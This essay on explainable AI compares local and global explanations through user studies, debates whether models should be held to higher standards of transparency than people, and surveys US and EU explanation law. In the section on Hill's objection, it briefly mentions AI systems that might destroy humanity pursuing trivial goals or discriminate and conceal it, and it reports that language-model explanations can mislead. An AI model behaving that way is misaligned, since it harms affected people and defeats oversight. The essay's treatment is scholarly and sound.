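| Global, smaller tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Global, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

People felt they understood all four explanations about equally well, but they made significantly more errors with the global ones. They made the most errors with the explanation that had the highest average rating.

This result only partly favors local explanations, because readers of the global explanation had more to take in. The correct answer for a global explanation included every feature in the tree, while for a local one it included only the features in one rule. Someone who made no errors with a local explanation might know nothing about the rest of the tree. Nobody had to predict the model's output for another patient, so the study doesn't show which kind of explanation helps people understand the whole model better.

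Wording also caused errors. Some rules said that a patient was at high risk "even if" a feature suggested otherwise, and in the harder cases about half or more of the participants failed to mark that feature. Other participants mixed up the measures of cholesterol.

Local and global explanations may also be useful at different times. In an experiment from *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients who consulted a simulated system called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of their symptoms. When they didn't recover, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

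One group began with a global explanation, a tutorial about how MediBot starts with the most likely diagnosis and is therefore sometimes wrong. Another group got a local explanation every week, with a chart of how probable each disease was. A control group got no explanation.

The weekly explanations made people more satisfied, especially around the change of diagnosis. The tutorial did not, although it had warned them about this situation. But at the end, people who had taken the tutorial were more likely than the control group to say they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis.

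*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) summarises Alam's findings as showing that local explanations improved immediate satisfaction and global ones affected final judgements of understanding. But the weekly local explanations also improved the final judgements. Alam and Mueller write that the tutorial did better than the local explanations on two of the four final questions, but their pairwise comparisons show no significant difference between those groups on any question. People who had watched one disease become less likely and another more likely could presumably work out MediBot's general method. The final judgements were also self-ratings, and nobody had to predict how MediBot would diagnose another patient.

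### A formula that everyone can see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people's predictions in four experiments. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model, which was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Both versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary flats, so any differences in people's behaviour for those flats came from how the researchers presented the model.

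The two-feature formula starts from a constant and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It is short and describes the model completely. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it were best at guessing the model's predictions. In a pilot for the third, people who saw it made estimates closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction, probably because they had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot.

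The eight-feature formula was just as complete, but the people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw no formula. Eight weights are few enough to work through on paper, but doing so for one flat after another takes some effort.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have seen why, but in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who hadn't seen it.

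One possible reason is that participants had just guessed the model's prediction. Those who had seen the formula guessed more accurately, so they had a high price in mind when they made their own estimate. Or they may have been so busy with the numbers that they missed the unusual combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people priced all the flats before they saw the model, and the formula did no harm. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and half the participants were warned about the unusual combination. Without the warning, the formula still made people worse at correcting the price. With the warning, it made no significant difference. So guessing can't be the whole reason, and distraction fits the results better.

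Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves found the formula very useful for spotting errors, and used it to work out which flats the model would overprice. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price flats, they were looking for the model's weaknesses.

### Predicting a model or working with it

The task can change which explanations people prefer. In Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, a simulated AI judged from photographs whether a meal had more than a certain percentage of fat. It explained each judgement either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

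When people had to predict the AI's judgement, 62% preferred the similar meals. When they had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's advice, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the advice was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals.

In the prediction task, people correctly predicted the AI's answer 64% of the time with either explanation. They also knew each meal's true fat content. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, they would have done better by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer.

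Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people who have to predict an AI's decisions must study its explanations, while people making a decision themselves can skip them. A prediction test can therefore show what people are able to learn from an explanation, but not whether they will use it at work.

Studies of global explanations disagree for a similar reason, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). In some studies, global explanations improved understanding and made people less likely to trust a model too much. In others, they added to people's workload without improving performance. They tended to help with predictions from data, such as the risk that someone will reoffend, where users wanted to know the effect of each variable. They did not help when users could check a prediction by reading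 a text.

### Explanations written by language models

In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust higher when they saw visual explanations of a model together with a language model's fluent written explanation than when they saw the visual explanations alone. But Chromik and colleagues' participants also felt they understood more after seeing explanations, and they did only slightly better than chance on the test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that illusions of understanding will grow as answers become easier to get, because people may think they know whatever they can quickly look up or ask an AI.

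A language model's explanation of its own answer can also mislead people about its other answers. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says that they can't, its explanation misled the reader about how it answers such questions. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use language models' explanations to predict the models' answers to related questions. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and the more convincing ones were no more reliable.

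*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studies how often explanations persuade people that a wrong answer is right. The best explanation depended on what people already knew. Those who could solve a problem themselves did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning. For those who were somewhat familiar with the problem but not confident, the summary was the worst explanation, and arguments for and against the answer worked best. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the answer alone.

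Giving people arguments for and against an answer is a sensible way to help them judge it. But someone could check a model's answers this way for months without learning which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong.

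## Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

The explanations people get from models are often incomplete or wrong, but so are the ones they get from each other. A magistrate may sincerely give the wrong reason for refusing bail, and she couldn't list everything that influenced her. Some philosophers conclude that we shouldn't demand better explanations from models than we accept from people.

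We do understand people less well than we think. But one model can decide far more cases than one person, and we can test it in ways that we can't test a person. So it is reasonable to ask for a global explanation of a model, even though we could never get one of a judge. Most current laws require only the reasons for a particular decision.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold AI to a double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, disagrees with them but sets out their argument neatly. Slightly reworded, it runs:

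1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that these systems become more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that people rely heavily on hunches and first impressions when they judge whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. A loan officer may prefer well-groomed applicants, much as American judges seem to prefer well-groomed defendants, and then give a more respectable reason, which she herself believes. Her brain is also largely a black box, even to scientists.

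The second premise depends on what explanations are for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to explain what something does: by its physical make-up (the physical stance), by how its parts work together (the design stance), or by its beliefs and desires, treating it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we might say she is saving for a house and thinks she spent too much last week. A complete record of her brain activity would be far longer and would not help her friends understand why she stayed in.

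Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form. A judge has more beliefs to cite than Mary does, but nobody expects him to explain how his neurons produced the sentence. An AI system that does part of a judge's work should therefore only have to give the same kind of explanation, such as which facts about a prisoner raised his risk score most.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to demands like that of a House of Lords committee, which concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy AI with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. Zerilli and colleagues argue that patients and defendants would lose the benefits of better systems for the sake of a transparency that doctors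 and judges don't offer either.

### Do we understand people as well as we think?

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest that people seem more transparent than they are because we imagine how we would make a decision ourselves and assume that others decide the same way. We are less inclined to do this with an algorithm because it is less like us.

About 400 online workers took part in each of three experiments. One was about a judge who assesses whether a prisoner would reoffend, another about a recruiter who reviews job applicants' videos, and the third about a radiologist who looks for osteoarthritis in scans. About half the participants in each experiment instead read about an algorithm that did the same work. Everyone rated how well they understood the process from 1 to 7, some immediately and others after having to explain it in detail.

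| Decision | Human, rated immediately | Algorithm, rated immediately | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job applicants' videos | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Osteoarthritis in scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding immediately thought they understood the human much better than the algorithm. Those who first tried to explain the process rated their understanding 1.75 to 2.18 points lower for humans and 0.56 to 1.21 points lower for algorithms. The illusion of explanatory depth is therefore stronger for human decisions than for algorithmic ones.

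Two more experiments, with 400 people each, tested whether people were projecting their own thinking onto others. This time, everyone gave a rating before and after trying to explain. In one experiment, some participants heard that it is easy to judge who will reoffend and that ordinary people are good at it, while others heard the opposite. After people tried to explain the judge's decisions, their ratings for him fell by 1.38 points in the first group but only 0.48 in the second. What people heard had no reliable effect on how far ratings for the algorithm fell.

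In the other experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm. Doing this reduced the fall for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36, but again had no reliable effect for the algorithm.

These results support the suspicion that we overestimate how transparent people are. But they are all self-ratings, and nobody had to predict what a judge or an algorithm would decide, so some of the extra confidence in understanding people may be justified. Even after trying to explain, people rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.80 points higher than their understanding of the recruiting algorithm. Perhaps they could have guessed more of the recruiter's decisions, since they would react to many applicants as the recruiter does.

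Bonezzi and colleagues also exaggerate when they write that judges have no obligation to explain how they make decisions. In many legal systems, judges have to give reasons for their main rulings, partly so that the losing side can appeal.

### Are people as opaque as models?

The philosopher Uwe Peters argued against the first premise in 2022, pointing out that people's stated reasons can affect their later decisions. When a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience, she commits herself to treating lack of experience as a reason in future. If she then appoints somebody with even less experience, her colleagues will probably object. She therefore tends to make her later decisions fit what she said, and her explanation may become true of her even if it began as a rationalisation. The software that explains a model usually has no such effect. If it wrongly attributes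 a prisoner's high risk score to his age, the model keeps calculating scores as before.

Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, in which people who had explained why they "chose" a face they had rejected tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. In a similar experiment on political opinions, researchers misled people about the answers they had just given. People's opinions changed and stayed changed for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for the new opinions.

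This is a real difference between people and models, but it helps future applicants more than the one who received the explanation. If the recruiter rejected him because of his accent but told him it was about experience, her explanation was false even if she judges later applicants by their experience.

Self-regulation also depends on somebody noticing the inconsistencies. Many of the people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, for example, followed the rules they had adopted only after the researchers showed them that their choices broke those rules. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But complaints may be rare because applicants hardly ever see more than one of a recruiter's decisions.

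Peters claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent than models. That seems right, particularly in courts and hospitals, where colleagues review decisions. But people are not more transparent than every model, because a rule list, unlike a recruiter, is guaranteed to follow its stated rules.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) raise another difficulty in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. We can explain a system from the intentional stance only if the beliefs we attribute to it help us predict what it will do. Suppose a network recognises dogs by raising one pixel's value to the seventh power and dividing by the cube of another. The network may be very accurate, but no ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity, so we can't cite the quantity as the network's reason. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such systems proper black boxes and think that for now we can explain them only from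 the design stance.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli in effect replies that a short explanation that reliably predicts a system's behaviour can often be good enough for judging a decision, even if it doesn't describe anything inside the system. The reasons people give for their actions are idealised in the same way. In one of his examples, researchers found that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "There is snow in this picture, and snow means a wolf" is the kind of reason a person might give, and we can see that it is a bad one without knowing more about the network.

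His test is essentially one of fidelity, so we have to measure whether each model passes it. Zerilli sees no basis for thinking that the reasons we attribute to models predict their behaviour any worse than people's reasons predict theirs. But Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid to show that a few beliefs can predict a complicated system. They studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. On Zerilli's reading, they found that two facts, an offender's age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict the tool's output, although it uses 137. But Dressel and Farid mainly compared accuracy, and found that a formula with those two facts predicted *reoffending* about as well as COMPAS did. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, so this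 finding doesn't establish that the formula predicts COMPAS's output.

Zerilli also accepts that the beliefs we cite to explain one decision may not hold for the model as a whole, and may even contradict those we would cite for other decisions. So even if he is right about everything else, he has shown only that models can match people in local explanations.

### Is the human standard good enough?

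Even if people and models are equally opaque, we may have tolerated opaque judges only because we had no alternative. Equal treatment could also mean demanding more of people, for instance by making recruiters score every applicant on the same written criteria. The experiments on the illusion of understanding support demanding more of people just as much as demanding less of machines.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we should make important decisions as transparent as we reasonably can, and that we can often make algorithms' decisions more transparent than people's. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft's software could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor, which was faulty. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. To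 prevent another crash, we also need to know that one faulty sensor was enough to make the software push the nose down.

The two sides are closer here than they seem, since Zerilli agrees that malfunctions can call for explanations of a system's design. The aircraft's software followed rules that engineers had written, so it wasn't opaque AI. The case shows that the people who maintain a system need to know how it works, though not everyone it affects may need to. But Günther and Kasirzadeh also make a more general point that is harder to answer. People choose how to build a model, so they are responsible for its design in a way that nobody is responsible for the design of a judge's brain.

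Much then depends on whether the extra transparency makes the model less accurate. With tabular data such as credit records, readable models often lose little or no accuracy, so a lender that chooses an opaque one needs a good reason. With medical images, a readable model might miss tumours that an opaque one would find, so Zerilli and colleagues' worry about losing better systems is much more serious.

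Hill rejects the second premise because human thinking is opaque in familiar ways. People have similar brains and long experience of one another, so we know roughly what can go wrong. A recruiter may favour applicants who resemble her, but she won't do something that no human being has ever done. AI systems differ greatly from each other, change quickly and may fail in entirely new ways. Hill mentions the fear that a powerful system could destroy humanity while pursuing some trivial goal, and the more ordinary worry that models will discriminate in new ways and find new ways to hide it. Plausible reasons for each decision offer little reassurance if they might conceal one of these failures.

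This objection is persuasive, although Hill exaggerates how uniform and well understood people are. Few of us would have guessed that judges are less likely to detain defendants with heavy faces. Addressing the objection also requires studying how the model behaves over many cases, including strange ones, rather than giving better reasons for individual decisions. A dangerous tendency might not affect any of the decisions that people ask about.

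David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argued in 2023 that decision-makers owe people due consideration as well as good decisions, and that using an opaque model can violate this duty. For example, a lender might refuse you because of a low score without anyone there knowing what the score reflects. It could reflect your record of repaying debts or the time of day when you filled in the form. Even if the model is right about most applicants, nobody has made sure that your score was based on relevant grounds.

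The lender can show consideration in advance by checking that the model is accurate for people like you and ignores irrelevant features. This is a better reply than saying that loan officers sometimes decide on a whim too, because an officer who does so also fails in her duty. To make these checks, the lender would have to understand the model fairly well, but it might not need a full account of every decision.

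### One model, many decisions

This debate is mostly about explaining single decisions. People and models differ more when it comes to explaining how they decide in general.

Suppose it costs £100,000 to produce and properly test a global explanation. That is 20p per application for a model that handles 500,000 loan applications, but £200 per application for a magistrate who hears 500 bail applications, and we would have to start again for her colleague. A model's mistakes also reach more people. If a loan officer irrationally dislikes applicants who have recently moved house, those applicants can try another branch, but if every branch uses the same model, they will get the same answer everywhere.

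Auditors can also run experiments on models that wouldn't work on people. An auditor can take 10,000 real applications, change only the applicant's sex in each and count how many of the model's decisions change. A loan officer given the same test would get tired and soon realise what the auditor was doing. The auditor can test a copy of the model, so that no real applicants are affected, and can inspect the model's weights if the company permits it.

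Companies often don't permit global explanations of their models, because they regard the models as trade secrets. They may also soon replace a model, and then somebody has to check whether the explanation holds for the new one. People have a better claim to secrecy. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the idea, that a double standard might be justified because people have a right to privacy and machines don't.

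On the other hand, we can question a person. A defendant's lawyer can tell the magistrate that one of the missed hearings was the court's mistake and ask whether this changes anything. The magistrate can consider a fact that no form has a box for, and she has to answer for her decision afterwards. We can also question a language model, but it has no reputation to lose if its next decision contradicts its answer.

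### What the law requires

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons when they refuse somebody credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, often in stock phrases, for example that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with the credit limits. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so it involves no double standard.

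A list of reasons can be true without being much help. In the simplified loan example, an applicant with low income and high debt might get both as reasons. She couldn't tell from the list whether paying off her debt would be enough to get the loan. (It wouldn't, because the model refuses everyone with low income.)

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are mainly decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the article requires an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

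The EU's Court of Justice largely settled what explanation people are entitled to for an automated decision in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from her personal data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

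This is mainly a right to a local explanation, because the customer is entitled only to the "principles" behind her own result. An explanation like "You would have passed with a higher income" may be true of her but reveal very little about how the model treats anyone else, as we would expect from the theorems on local explanations.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the GDPR's right, it is a right to a local explanation, but it can also apply when a person makes the final decision with the help of AI.

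Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main duties for these systems, so the right may still have applied since August 2026. Even if it has, a bank may find it hard to explain a system that its supplier doesn't yet have to document.

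Some EU laws require global information. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic and main design choices for the authorities, but not for the public. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users the main parameters of the systems that recommend content to them. Such a list of features is the most modest kind of global explanation, and critics say that such rules don't match how these systems work.

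A 2016 French law provides for both global and case-specific explanations. Someone affected by an algorithmic administrative decision can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics, and for the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to her case.

### Who needs which explanation?

Someone whose loan application was rejected usually wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what she could do differently. An accurate local explanation is best for this. It should include the income figure the lender used, so that she can correct any error in it, and the income that would have been enough with her present debt. A complete account of the lender's policy would mostly be about other people. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who study technology law, argue that people who complain about an algorithm often want somebody to act, which an explanation alone doesn't achieve.

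A loan applicant can't learn from a local explanation whether the lender treats people like her fairly. For example, the program at St George's Hospital Medical School used surnames and places of birth to score applicants. A rejected applicant might have learned that his score was too low, but not that people with the same record and an English surname scored higher. Finding that out required comparing many applicants.

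Auditors therefore need a global explanation, with its fidelity reported separately for the groups they are concerned about. They also need to run the model on cases they choose, since a company could otherwise pick cases on which the explanation does well. Edwards and Veale suggest that auditors could examine a system's inputs and outputs without inspecting its internal workings. This would have been enough to expose the program at St George's, but it can easily miss behaviour that only a very rare input triggers.

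An institution can give auditors full access to its decision policy without publishing it. If a lender published its whole policy, applicants would know whether they qualified, but the dishonest ones would also know which answers to falsify.

Developers have to change the system, so they often need to know how it produces its outputs as well as what they are. A regional explanation can show them where to look, for example by revealing that a network mistakes huskies for wolves mainly in snowy pictures. They can then collect more pictures of huskies in snow, or look for the part of the network that responds to snow. Explanations for developers can be long and technical, because developers have weeks to study them. A developer who finds that a hospital's model rates asthma as protective has to work out whether the records, the training or the software caused this. A patient with asthma and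 pneumonia needs to know why the model would recommend sending her home, and whether it is wrong.
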